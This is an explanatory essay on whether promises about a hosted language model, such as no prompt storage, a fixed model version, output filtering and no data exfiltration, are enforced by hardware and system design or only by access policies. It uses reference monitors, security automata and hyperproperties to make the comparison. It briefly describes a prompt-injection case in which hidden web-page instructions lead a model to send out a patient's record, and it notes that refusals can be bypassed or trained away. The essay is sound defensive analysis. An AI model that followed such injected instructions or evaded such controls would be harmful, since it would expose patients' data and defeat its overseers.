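# Enforcing limits on AI behaviour by hardware and system design, compared with access policies

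## The parts of a model-serving system and who controls them

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, its *weights*, and a program that uses them to continue text. Most users of an advanced model do not have this file. They send text over a network to computers that someone else runs, and those computers send back an answer. The *model-serving stack* is all the hardware and software between the request and the answer. The *operator* is whoever runs the stack and can change its software or settings.

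Operators of model-serving systems may promise, for example, that they keep no copy of a request or that a safety filter checks each answer. An operator can back such a promise with an access policy, a rule about who may do what, which somebody with the right authority can later change. Or it can build the hardware and software so that breaking the promise would take more than its ordinary powers. The user sees the same text box either way, so telling the two apart requires first identifying the parts of the system and who can change each one.

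### A hospital and its four promises

Take an invented hospital whose doctors use a chat service. The contract contains four promises:

1. The service does not store prompts (the text that goes into the model).
2. The model version named in the contract is the one that answers.
3. Every answer passes a stated filter. Here the filter withholds any drug dose above the maximum in the hospital's own drug list.
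4. The model cannot send data to outside addresses.

The hospital and its doctors are the user. The operator is a company that sells chat services to hospitals. It licenses the model from the developer, the firm that trained it, and rents machines from a data-centre owner, who bought the processors from a chip maker. Real arrangements can have more or fewer than these five parties. When somebody uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and operator. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) distinguishes eight roles and separates, for example, the firm that serves a model from the firm that supplies the machines.

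CoSAI's aim is to give each component exactly one party that must answer for it. Answering for a part and being able to change it are different things, though, and the four promises turn on the second. In the hospital's case the powers fall like this:

| Part | What it does | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Shows the chat page, encrypts the text | Hospital (the computer), operator (the page) |
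| Network gateway | Admits requests and routes them | Operator |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Operator |
| Input filter | Blocks or alters requests | Operator; developer, if it supplies one |
| Inference server | Loads the model and runs it | Operator; data-centre owner, through the machine underneath |
| Weights | Determine what the model produces | Developer (new versions), operator (which copy it loads) |
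| Accelerator | Does the arithmetic | Chip maker (design, built-in software), data-centre owner (updates) |
| Output filter | Blocks or alters answers | Operator; developer, if it supplies one |
| Tools | Carry out searches and other actions for the model | Operator |
| Logs | Record what happened | Whoever runs the part that writes them |

### From the doctor's screen to the model

A doctor pastes a patient's name and blood results into the chat page and asks for the right dose of an antibiotic. The browser encrypts the text before sending it, using an *encryption key*, a secret number that makes text unreadable to anyone who lacks it. The browser and the operator's gateway agree on the key at the start of the connection, so whoever runs the networks between them can't read the text.

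That encryption ends at the gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens (word fragments) a day across more than 100 models. The gateway decrypts the connection and holds the whole request in memory. It then checks who is asking, finds the model's name in the request, looks the name up in a registry, checks whether this caller may use that model, fetches the vendor's credential and rewrites the request's destination address.

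PayPal's administrators can change the vendor or region behind a model name by editing the registry, without changing the application that made the request. The caller need not know where the model runs. For a company that uses several vendors, this is much of the reason to have a gateway. For the hospital, it means that promise 2 depends on a registry entry before the request reaches any model. The gateway also affects promise 1, because it copies traffic to a separate metrics service. Sasidharan and colleagues report that this service computes its figures without keeping the content, but PayPal chose that setup and could change it.

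Some of PayPal's callers identify themselves with a signed token. A *digital signature* is a value computed from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The gateway can therefore verify a token without asking the service that issued it.

Application software then adds text to the doctor's question. According to *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), the application layer adds the system prompt, a description of each tool and any earlier output the model will need, and the serving layer receives an ordinary model call. The doctor typed perhaps a tenth of the model's input. Under CoSAI's scheme, the customer is always responsible for the typed question. The application's developer is responsible for the system prompt when the customer buys a finished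 service, and the customer is responsible for it when renting a platform or bare machines. Our hospital bought a finished service, so the operator writes the system prompt and can rewrite it overnight.

The input filter is a *guardrail*, a filter or rule outside the model that inspects requests, answers or tool calls and can block them. Microsoft's guidance on dividing responsibility for AI services places one guardrail on the platform that runs the model and another in the application, where it also covers traffic with plugins and data sources. Different companies may run the platform and the application. PayPal's filter can block a request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace each detected value with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the answer. Substitution would suit the hospital better than masking, since a model cannot adjust a dose for age if the date of birth is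 masked. However, detection is probabilistic, so the filter will miss some names.

### The inference server and the weights

A large service runs many copies of the serving engine, each with its own copy of the weights. A router sends each call to one engine, based partly on how busy that engine is and partly on whether it has already processed the same opening text. Two questions from one doctor can go to different engines, so promise 2 holds only if every engine has loaded the right version.

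The operator determines that version through ordinary server settings. vLLM is a common open-source inference server, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the options an operator can set when starting it. `--model` selects the weights, while `--served-model-name` sets the name in the "model" field of each response. The two need not match, so the field shows whatever name the operator entered. `--revision` selects the model version, with a default if the operator leaves it out. `--quantization` selects a method for compressing the weights, which saves memory and can change the answers slightly while the name stays the same. The server logs requests only if the operator adds `--enable-log-requests`, and a further option logs the answers as well. `--middleware` inserts the operator's own code into the request path. All of these options have legitimate uses.

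Using them takes *administrator access*, the power to install software, change settings and read a machine's files and memory. Somebody must have this access to keep the machine running. The operator's engineers have it over the server program, and the data-centre owner's staff have it over the physical machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers confidential computing, indicates how far this access reaches. Confidential computing isolates a running workload from the administrators of its own machine, and the document lists what that isolation protects against: a host administrator reading the workload's memory, somebody copying unencrypted weights from the disk, somebody extracting keys from a standard secret store, and the usual debugging tools. Without the isolation, a sufficiently privileged employee can do these things. With or without it, the data-centre owner can cut the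 power or the network.

The weights sit in the memory of an *accelerator*, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic. The developer trained them and issues new versions, but an operator with a readable copy can train it further or load a different one. An operator that only forwards requests to the developer's service has no copy, so the developer operates this part of the system. To compare two copies, engineers use a *hash*, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer could publish the hash of the version named in the hospital's contract, but the hospital still couldn't see which file the server had loaded.

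### The answer's way back

Who controls the output filter depends on the vendor. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of four large providers and finds four designs. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers configure. Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm and keeps some other filters fixed. Anthropic filters on its own servers under its own policy. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that has no effect unless the customer's software calls it.

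The hospital's dose filter belongs to the operator, which can edit the drug list or switch the filter off. The operator also decides what happens when the filter crashes. PayPal's rule is to block a request when a data-protection check cannot finish, which engineers call failing closed. Envoy, the program on which PayPal built its gateway, can also be set to let traffic through unchecked. The word "every" in promise 3 is accurate only if the operator sets the filter to fail closed.

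A filter can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several current Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request, and a developer can arrange for another Claude model to retry it. Anthropic's own chat product switches models automatically by default. Anthropic's help page lists Opus 5 as the current substitute when the checks block a Fable 5 question in biology, chemistry or the life sciences; the user sees a notice, and the reply is labelled with the name of the model that produced it. Because a hospital asks many life-science questions, keeping promise 3 under such an arrangement would regularly, though openly, break promise 2 unless the contract also named the substitute.

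Promise 4 applies to tools. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call (look up this drug, fetch this page), other software carries it out, using whatever network access the operator gave it. Of the four providers in Ansari's comparison, only OpenAI supplied a ready-made *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which tools run; the other three told customers how to build their own. Controlling the model gateway does not necessarily give control over tools, since PayPal governs them through a separate system. Tools can also send data to outside addresses that don't look suspicious. For example, a web search that includes the patient's name sends the name to the search company.

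Almost any of these parts can write logs, and the companies further along the chain keep their own. For promise 1, the hospital would have to ask about all of them. OpenAI removes the text of business customers' requests and answers from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, so a court can override a setting the company otherwise controls. OpenAI also offers account settings that leave customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Google's standard period for abuse monitoring is 90 days, according to Ansari. Sometimes the choice of model determines how long data is kept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed 30-day retention on business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A contract that named one of those models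 under promise 2 would have made promise 1 hard to keep.

Vendors also cache the processed form of long opening text for a while so that they don't have to process it twice. On one of its routes, PayPal's gateway requests a cache lifetime of an hour. Few engineers would call this cache a log, but the hospital's lawyers should have settled in the wording whether it counts as storing a prompt.

### Limits on the model and limits on the operator

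The four promises differ in whom they restrain. Promise 4 restrains the model. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the model, following them, tries to send a patient's record to a stranger, something in the stack has to block the attempt. Promise 4 does not restrain the operator's engineers, who could copy the record out themselves. Promises 1 and 2 restrain the operator. The model does not keep the logs or pick the weights that the server loads, so improving its behaviour would not help with either promise. Promise 3 restrains both, because the filter restrains the model's answers and the guarantee that the filter always runs restrains the people who could turn it off.

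Ansari similarly separates the developer, the deployer (here the operator), the user and anyone who retrains the model as possible adversaries. He observes that most writers on controlling deployed models assume a cooperative deployer, one that follows its documented procedures, reports honestly and applies the filters it has declared. A hospital that accepts this assumption needs only limits on the model. Otherwise, it can trust a filter only as much as it trusts the person who can edit it.

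A design can limit what the model does without limiting what the operator's staff can do, or the reverse. If the operator runs the model on a machine with no tools and no route to the internet, the model cannot send the patient's record anywhere, but the operator's staff can read and keep every word the doctor typed. If the operator instead seals the server's memory against all administrators and gives the model a web-search tool, nobody at the company can look at the record, but the model can send out the patient's name in a search query.

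Sealing the memory is not enough to guarantee even promise 1. NVIDIA notes that its isolation does not protect against an application that logs the requests it handles, and in the hospital's case the operator wrote the application. Limits on the operator must also specify which company they bind. In NVIDIA's scheme, the company that runs the machines must not see the weights or the decrypted memory, the customer must not see the weights, and the model's developer must not see the customer's logs. A contract that restricts the operator but does not mention the data-centre owner places no new limits on the owner's administrators.

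## Locked doors and policies: what makes a guarantee structural

Suppose the hospital wants to keep people out of its records room. It can hang a sign forbidding entry, fit a lock and give the only key to the records manager, or brick up the doorway. The sign stops only people who choose to obey it. The lock stops everyone except the manager, whom it restrains no more than a sign would. The wall stops her too, unless she hires a builder to knock through it, which would take a day's work and leave a hole.

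A *structural guarantee* is a promise that a named party cannot break with its ordinary powers unless it defeats hardware or cryptography, or leaves evidence that others will see. A party's ordinary powers are whatever it can do with the access its work gives it. The operator of the hospital's chat service can edit settings, install software, restart servers and give its staff orders, but it can't normally extract a key from a sealed chip. A technician at the data centre has fewer passwords but can open the machine's case and plug in devices, so a design that stops the operator's engineers may not stop the technician.

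An attacker's resources also matter. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. A person typing each guess at a terminal would need weeks to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

Most services rely on *policy-based access control*, meaning access policies stored as settings or text that an authorised person can change. The same arrangement can be a policy for one party and a structural guarantee against another. For example, the lock on the hospital's records room is a structural guarantee against visitors, but the manager stays out only because the hospital has told her to.

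### Preventing a breach and exposing one

A wall prevents entry, while other designs let a breach happen but make it visible. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next person to use it will see the damage. If the papers were a battle plan, the army could then draw up a different one.

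Saltzer and Schroeder thought this hard to apply to computers, because an intruder usually damages nothing physical and a clever one can erase the record of the intrusion. A log therefore counts as evidence only if the party whose conduct it records cannot alter or erase it. If the operator keeps the log of its own engineers' actions on its own server, the hospital must still trust the operator.

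How much it helps to see a breach also depends on what was promised. If the operator swaps the model version and the hospital finds out the next morning, its pharmacists can recheck the previous day's doses. But if an engineer copies out patient records, finding out does not make them private again. The prospect of discovery may still deter the operator, which could lose contracts, but it will do less to deter an engineer who has already resigned.

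### The reference monitor

An *enforcement point* is a component that an action must pass through and that can refuse it. The standard account of what makes one trustworthy comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions. The panel worried most about a malicious user who was authorised to use the machine and able to write programs for it. Such a user could search the operating system for a flaw, take control of it and read any file. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code could access any part of memory unchecked. A mistake almost anywhere in it could expose everything, and there was too much code for anyone to verify.

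Anderson's remedy was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a running program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with what the user may do, including the kind of access (reading only, or reading and writing). He set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this:

- It must be tamperproof. If someone can alter it, nobody can vouch for its decisions.
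- The system must always invoke it, for every program. Anderson included the operating system itself, which existing designs largely exempted.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of *complete mediation* requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The hospital's dose filter fails this requirement if the operator's engineers bypass it for ten minutes while they restart a crashed server, however well it works for the rest of the year. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then.

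*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. To keep the hospital's fourth promise, that the model cannot send data to outside addresses, the operator could give the tools a list of permitted addresses or a list of forbidden ones. The permitted list is safer because an omission blocks access, so if someone leaves out the drug database, a doctor complains the same afternoon. If someone leaves a dangerous address off the forbidden list, data can flow there for months without anybody noticing.

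Anderson designed the reference monitor to guard against users. The monitor looks up each user's permissions in a stored record, and Anderson expected those permissions to change frequently, so he wanted the secure core to include programs for administering them. An officer authorized to edit the record could give himself access to any file, and a monitor that met all three requirements would correctly let him in. The company that operates the hospital's chat service is in the same position because it writes the monitor's rules. A flawless reference monitor can be a structural guarantee against the model and the doctors without restraining that company.

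### Who can change the rule

Operating-system researchers were meanwhile separating policies, or rules, from the mechanisms that carry them out. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA* (Levin, Cohen and colleagues, 1975) describes this separation as a basic design principle of Hydra, an operating system built at Carnegie-Mellon University for a machine that combined up to 16 small computers (*The Hydra System*). Hydra's kernel, its privileged core, consisted almost entirely of mechanisms for scheduling work, managing memory and protecting data. Ordinary programs outside the kernel supplied the policies. Levin and colleagues wrote that the few policy decisions left in the kernel served only to settle competing claims on the hardware fairly.

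A companion paper, Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, explains that Hydra had no fixed rule on whether a file's creator could withdraw somebody's permission to read it. One mechanism allowed withdrawal, and another, called *freezing*, prevented it for a user who wanted a guarantee in advance that access would last. The same kernel could therefore support both a rule that changed every day and a rule that the creator could no longer change.

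Mechanism and policy are not completely separate. *HYDRA Cmmp An Experimental Computer System* (1981) describes some of the kernel's mechanisms as "really parametrized policies". The kernel made the rapid scheduling decisions itself, within settings that outside software chose. The builder of a mechanism usually decides part of the policy by choosing which settings exist.

Modern access control divides the work in a similar way. In the zero-trust and attribute-based models of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Zero trust means that a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. Attribute-based control bases decisions on facts such as the caller's role and the type of data.

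A policy differs from a structural guarantee in who can change the rule and who would find out. Policy-based access control also uses mechanisms, often good ones. PayPal's gateway, for example, can reliably block a forbidden call. It is still a policy because an administrator can edit the registry, and a developer whose call then goes to a different vendor may not notice.

To trace the first of these, Saltzer and Schroeder suggested checking whether a user has permission to read a file now, then whether he can change the permissions, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on. For the promise that the service stores no prompts, the chain might begin with an engineer who cannot switch on request logging. Her manager can give her the right, and the head of operations can overrule the manager. As long as everyone in the chain works for the operator, the promise is a policy for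 the hospital, even though the engineer cannot override it herself.

### Hard cases

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a poison. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion article, concludes that a trained model fails all three of Anderson's requirements. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, so a document can override the instructions. A stranger's text can cause a model with tools to misuse its authority. Nobody can audit the billions of numbers in a model as they could a short program.

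A model's refusal also fails to meet the definition of a structural guarantee. A user can sometimes get round it just by typing, and an operator with a readable copy of the weights can train it away. Retraining takes more work than changing a setting, and a refusal that holds in nearly every conversation prevents a good deal of harm. But it is still a tendency, and a developer can at most estimate how often it fails.

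The operator's system prompt is an even weaker restraint, because the model receives it only as more text, alongside whatever the doctor has pasted in.

The dose filter is a better candidate because it runs outside the model. If every answer must pass through it and it fails closed, neither the model nor a doctor can get a dose past it that it recognises as too high. For the administrator, however, the filter is only a policy, because the administrator can switch it off. The Next Web recommends a similar layer, a small policy engine that checks each action the model proposes, and calls it tamperproof because nobody can get around its rules by arguing with it. That is fair for the model and people who send it text, but the company that runs the engine can still edit the rules, so the article should specify whom the engine is tamperproof against.

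Suppose, then, that the filter has two switches, each with its own key, and stops only when both are off. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend such two-key designs, which banks use for safe-deposit boxes, because a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to defeat the protection. If two of the operator's engineers hold the keys, neither can disable the filter alone, but the operator can instruct both to do so, and the arrangement therefore does not bind the operator. It would bind the operator if the hospital's chief pharmacist held one of the keys and the operator had no way to run the service without the filter.

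A server with no network link needs no filter on outgoing traffic, so nobody can misconfigure one. A data-centre technician can connect the server with a cable in about a minute, so a guarantee that covers technicians would also need a seal on the socket or a camera in the room. A firewall setting that blocks the same traffic has the same effect on the model, but the operator can reverse it from a desk.

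Finally, if a manufacturer built a model's weights into the wiring of a chip, nobody could rewrite them after production, so the operator could not retrain the model or strip out its refusals. The operator could still send the doctor's question to a different chip, so the promise about which model answers would still depend on the operator. The developer could not correct flaws in the refusals without making new chips, which would benefit users who had found a way round them.

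### The argument for locking rules in

The case for structural guarantees comes down to a short argument:

1. A rule that its keeper can waive binds the keeper only while the keeper wishes it to.
2. A suitable mechanism removes the keeper's power to waive the rule.
3. So a user who has such a mechanism need not trust the keeper.

A rule that an operator can waive may still bind it through a contract, because breaking the contract can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of customers. Saltzer and Schroeder accept that measures outside the computer, such as contracts, can replace some of the protection its internal mechanisms would provide. A contract is enough for many promises, but it relies on the risk that a breach will be discovered, and the hospital cannot see the operator's server settings.

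The keeper's wishes can also change for reasons unrelated to its honesty. Another company may buy the operator, or a court may order it to keep records. An intruder may steal an administrator's password and then waive any rule the administrator can. For a hospital that trusts its operator completely, the risk of such a theft is probably the best reason to want a mechanism. The claim is still true in a weaker form: a waivable rule holds as long as everyone who can waive it either wants to keep it or fears discovery.

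A mechanism may remove the power to waive a limit, but somebody can replace any mechanism that people build. The operator that installed the dose filter can install a version of the system without it, or route the hospital's questions to a machine that never had one. Replacing a mechanism can still be much harder than changing a setting. It may require a shutdown that customers notice, or another company's consent. For example, if the hardware loads only software that carries that company's digital signature, whoever holds the signing key, rather than the operator, has the power to waive the limit.

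A mechanism thus tends to transfer the power to waive a rule to someone else and seldom eliminates it. The transfer helps the hospital if the new holder has less reason to use that power or could not use it without being noticed, but it helps little if the new holder is a subsidiary of the operator.

The conclusion also doesn't follow if the user cannot see the mechanism. A sealed server and an ordinary one look identical from the doctor's browser. If the hospital has only the operator's word that the seal exists, it still has to trust the operator, though now to describe its own machines truthfully rather than to keep a rule.

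Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *open design* answers part of this. They held that a mechanism should depend on secret keys and never on a secret design, so that outsiders can review it and a sceptical user can check that it is adequate. But publishing a design does not prove that the operator has installed it. For that, the hospital would need something like *remote attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a distant machine. Apple lists "enforceable guarantees" among the requirements for its own AI servers and separately requires that outsiders be able to verify them.

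Even a mechanism the hospital can check covers only what it was built for. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could create false confidence in the system as a whole. Sealed memory does not stop an application inside the seal from logging what it reads, and for some rules, no monitor can observe a breach. The hospital can therefore stop relying on the operator's continuing goodwill only for what the mechanism covers, and there it relies instead on the hardware maker and whoever checked the design.

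### Exceptions, emergencies and mistaken rules

Rheumatologists prescribe methotrexate in small weekly doses, while oncologists sometimes give it, under close supervision, in doses many times larger. If the hospital's drug list contains only the rheumatologists' maximum, the dose filter will withhold correct answers from oncologists who ask about the larger doses. Under a policy, a pharmacist can ring the operator and have the entry changed within minutes. If the list is part of sealed software, the mistake stays in force until a new release has been built and reviewed.

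Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem in an office. The only employee in the finance department who can change access to a budget file falls ill. Her manager cannot let a colleague in, even temporarily, unless the employee foresaw the need. Worse, somebody could accidentally create a file that nobody can open. Hydra's freezing has the opposite risk. A file's creator who has made a colleague's access permanent cannot withdraw it later, even after learning that the colleague is selling the contents.

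Policies also leave room for appeal. A doctor who thinks the filter is wrong about her patient can ask someone with the authority to override it, who can consider facts the designers didn't anticipate. A mechanism with no override applies the designers' rule to every patient, including those for whom they would have made an exception. A structural guarantee is therefore only as good as the rule it enforces, and an operator can build in a bad rule as easily as a good one.

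These objections are serious for walls, but much less serious for doors that record who opens them. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot get in through it, insiders may use it only in an emergency, and it has an alarm. Saltzer and Schroeder looked at how other institutions handle exceptions. A savings bank may let a customer who has lost his passbook withdraw money, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. A manager may open an employee's locked cabinet with a key from the security office, which records the loan in a logbook.

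They describe how a computer could attach such conditions, which they call *prescripts*, to any change in permissions. The system might record who made the change, delay it for a day, hold it until a second person attempts the same change, or wait for a signal from a designated authority, much as the police wait for a warrant. Cohen and Jefferson add the case of a user who wants a trusted procedure to settle any attempt to withdraw her access through binding arbitration.

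With a prescript, the content of the rule can change, but only through a fixed procedure. If the operator cannot skip that procedure, it is itself a structural guarantee. For the dose filter, the hospital could ask for a design in which its chief pharmacist can correct the drug list at once, the operator cannot change the list, and both hold the record of every correction. The oncologists would then get their answers, and the operator still could not switch the filter off unnoticed.

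Any such override can also be misused, so it matters how often honest people need it and whether anyone can repair the damage from misuse. Doctors will regularly need exceptions to the dose filter, and a wrong refusal usually means a phone call to the pharmacy. That favours an easy override with a good record of its use. The operator, however, seldom needs to read stored prompts to keep the service running, and the damage can't be undone once somebody has copied a patient's history, which favours blocking access entirely. The operator may reasonably want to keep prompts for a few weeks to investigate misuse. If the hospital accepts this, it should instead ask the operator to promise to store them for a fixed period, under a key that the operator can use only with the hospital's consent.

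## Which rules about behaviour a mechanism can enforce

A hospital could write both "send nothing to outside addresses" and "give no dangerous advice" into its contract for a chat service. A few lines of code in the right place can enforce the first rule, but nobody knows how to write a program that enforces the second without mistakes, even if the program is tamperproof and every answer has to pass through it. Some rules are impossible for a mechanism to enforce because of when a breach becomes visible, and others because of their wording.

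### What a monitor can do by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems and hardware work this way. Such a mechanism has a record of the program's steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next, what it might have done instead, or what it does in other runs.

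Call the whole sequence of steps that a program takes a *run*. Schneider showed that a rule must meet three conditions before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later makes it acceptable again. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a breach pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
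3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a *safety property*. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety". It covers rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where an observer could point to the step at which the bad thing happened. In symbols, if P is the set of runs that the rule permits, P is a safety property when, for every run σ,

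σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. So every forbidden run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it permissible.

Access control is a safety property because a violation occurs at a specific step, when someone attempts an operation they have no right to perform. The rule "every doctor eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property. However long a doctor has waited, the answer could still arrive, so a monitor can never detect a violation at any step.

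Adding a deadline to a rule does not necessarily make it enforceable. "Every doctor gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, since a breach is evident once the ten seconds are up. But a monitor can only stop the program, which does not prevent the deadline from passing. Schneider uses almost the same example to show that some safety properties are also unenforceable. He adds the case of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but the seller can still do nothing at all. The hospital will therefore need a contract to make the chat service work, even if it uses a monitor to prevent misbehaviour.

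Safety properties are easy to combine. Two monitors in series enforce both of their rules, so an engineer can build a complicated rule from simple ones. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the original, but it stops some harmless runs and, in the extreme case, never lets the program start.

### Two states and one forbidden step

Schneider's main example is a rule that a program may send no message after it has read a file. For the hospital, the rule might be that the model's tools may send nothing to an outside address after opening a patient's file. A monitor can enforce this with an *automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state according to what it observes. Here it needs two:

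- *No file read* is the starting state. The tools may do anything. Opening a patient's file moves the automaton to the other state, and every other step leaves it where it is.
- In *file read*, the tools may do anything except send. The automaton has no move for a sending step, so the monitor stops the program when one comes up.

Suppose a doctor asks for an antibiotic dose and the model makes four tool calls:

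| Step | What the tools try to do | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch a public web page about the drug | No file read | Goes ahead; state stays the same |
| 2 | Open the patient's file | No file read | Goes ahead; state becomes *file read* |
| 3 | Calculate a dose from the kidney results | File read | Goes ahead; state stays the same |
| 4 | Search the web for drug interactions | File read | Monitor stops the program |

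Steps 1 and 4 are the same kind of action, but the monitor treats them differently because of a single stored fact. It does not check the contents of the search in step 4. The query may have contained only the names of two common drugs, in which case the rule blocked a search the doctor needed without protecting anyone.

Mistakes are much more likely in the definitions of "send" and "read" than in the automaton itself. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule holds only if the definition covers every one. For example, a tool might write to a shared folder that another program uploads each night. But the answer on the doctor's screen is also a message, and a definition broad enough to include it would stop the service from answering questions about a patient's file. A definition of "read"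 can also miss cases. If the doctor pastes the blood results into the chat box, the tools have opened no file, so the automaton stays in its starting state even though the patient's details are already in the conversation.

Engineers must also decide when to reset the automaton. Each new session normally gets a fresh one in the state *no file read*. But if the service lets the model keep notes between sessions, the notes can carry a patient's details past the reset. The tools must have no way to write to the automaton's memory, or a program could reset the state itself.

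### Changing what a program does

Computer scientists have studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. Some can suppress a single action and let the program continue, and others can insert an action of their own. A monitor that can do both is called an *edit automaton*.

How much these powers add depends on how closely the monitor must preserve the behaviour of a program that obeys the rule. If the program could produce any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass every permitted run through step by step and unchanged, it can still enforce only safety properties. The powers become useful when some differences between runs don't matter.

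A hospital might require every answer that states a dose to include its standard warning. This rule is not a safety property, because an answer that has given the dose without the warning can still comply if the warning comes next. The model produces its answer a few words at a time, so a monitor that can only halt the output must either stop it at the dose, which cuts off answers that would have complied, or wait, which lets some answers end without the warning.

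A monitor that can insert text adds the warning before the dose. If the model then adds its own, the doctor reads the warning twice, which does no harm. If a delay is acceptable, a monitor that can both suppress and insert text could instead hold back the dose until the warning arrives, then release both together. Either monitor enforces a rule that a halting monitor could not. This works because the warning is a fixed text. A monitor could insert the correct dose only if it could work out the dose itself, in which case the hospital would hardly need the model.

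### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

The hospital probably shares its chat service with other hospitals, and it will want a promise that their staff learn nothing from what its doctors type. Security researchers call one strict form of this *noninterference*, which means that deleting everything the protected users did would not change anything the other users observe.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why nobody can tell whether a program leaks a secret by checking its runs one at a time. For example, a program holds a secret bit, either 0 or 1. In one run, the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. If it chose that digit by tossing a coin, the output carries no information about the secret. If it copied the secret, the output reveals it. The run looks the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires a comparison with what the program prints when the secret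 is 0. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*.

Ruling out some of a system's possible runs can break secrecy, although it can never break a safety property. In their version of the example, a system may print 0, print 1, or print the secret bit. Both digits are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. A system with only the third option always prints the secret and so leaks it, even though every one of its runs was already possible in the original system.

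A chat service could leak information in a similar way through timing. Suppose it replies faster when it has recently processed the same opening text. A doctor at one hospital types a passage, and an hour later someone at another hospital types the same passage and gets an unusually quick reply. Nothing in that exchange breaks a rule. Whether the speed carried information depends on how long the reply would have taken if the doctor had not typed the passage, which a monitor cannot observe.

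When a mechanism can't enforce a rule exactly, engineers usually enforce a stricter one. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow actually enforce a rule that prohibits both the flow and some harmless behaviour. The ban on sending after reading is one example. Giving each hospital its own server would be another, though it would be expensive.

The alternative is to analyse the design before anyone runs it, because an analyst with the program's code can reason about all of its runs. Clarkson and Schneider showed that established proof methods work for one class of hyperproperties, though they had no complete method for all of them. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the logics and algorithms developed since, including some for monitoring. Finkbeiner counts robustness among the requirements that need several runs. For example, checking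 whether rewording a question changes the recommended dose requires asking it in both wordings.

### Rules about bytes and rules about meaning

By the definition above, "give no dangerous advice" looks like a safety property, because a dangerous answer is a definite step that no later step can undo. The automaton moves by applying a yes-or-no test to each step. Schneider also requires that a program be able to compute the result for every possible step, and this requirement makes the rule difficult to enforce.

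A program can run many useful tests, such as comparing a destination with a list of addresses, verifying the signature on a request, counting characters, or checking that a file has the expected hash. It needs only the data it is checking and the stored rule, and anyone who repeats the test will get the same result. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls limits of this sort on a model's text *syntactic*, and gives the example of a ban on a set list of slurs. A ban on instructions for illegal activities is *semantic*, because it concerns what the text means.

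One type of semantic rule provably has no perfect test. For example, a provider might want to block malicious programs written by a model. *Rice's theorem*, a classical result, covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Glukhov and colleagues infer that no filter can reliably recognise every harmful program.

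People often apply this theorem too broadly. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically cover real ones, though they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also allows a filter that is right about most programs, or one that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless. It does not apply to medical advice in ordinary English, where the difficulty is that "dangerous" has no exact definition. A dose that is right for one patient may kill another, and two competent pharmacists may disagree about whether it is safe for a third.

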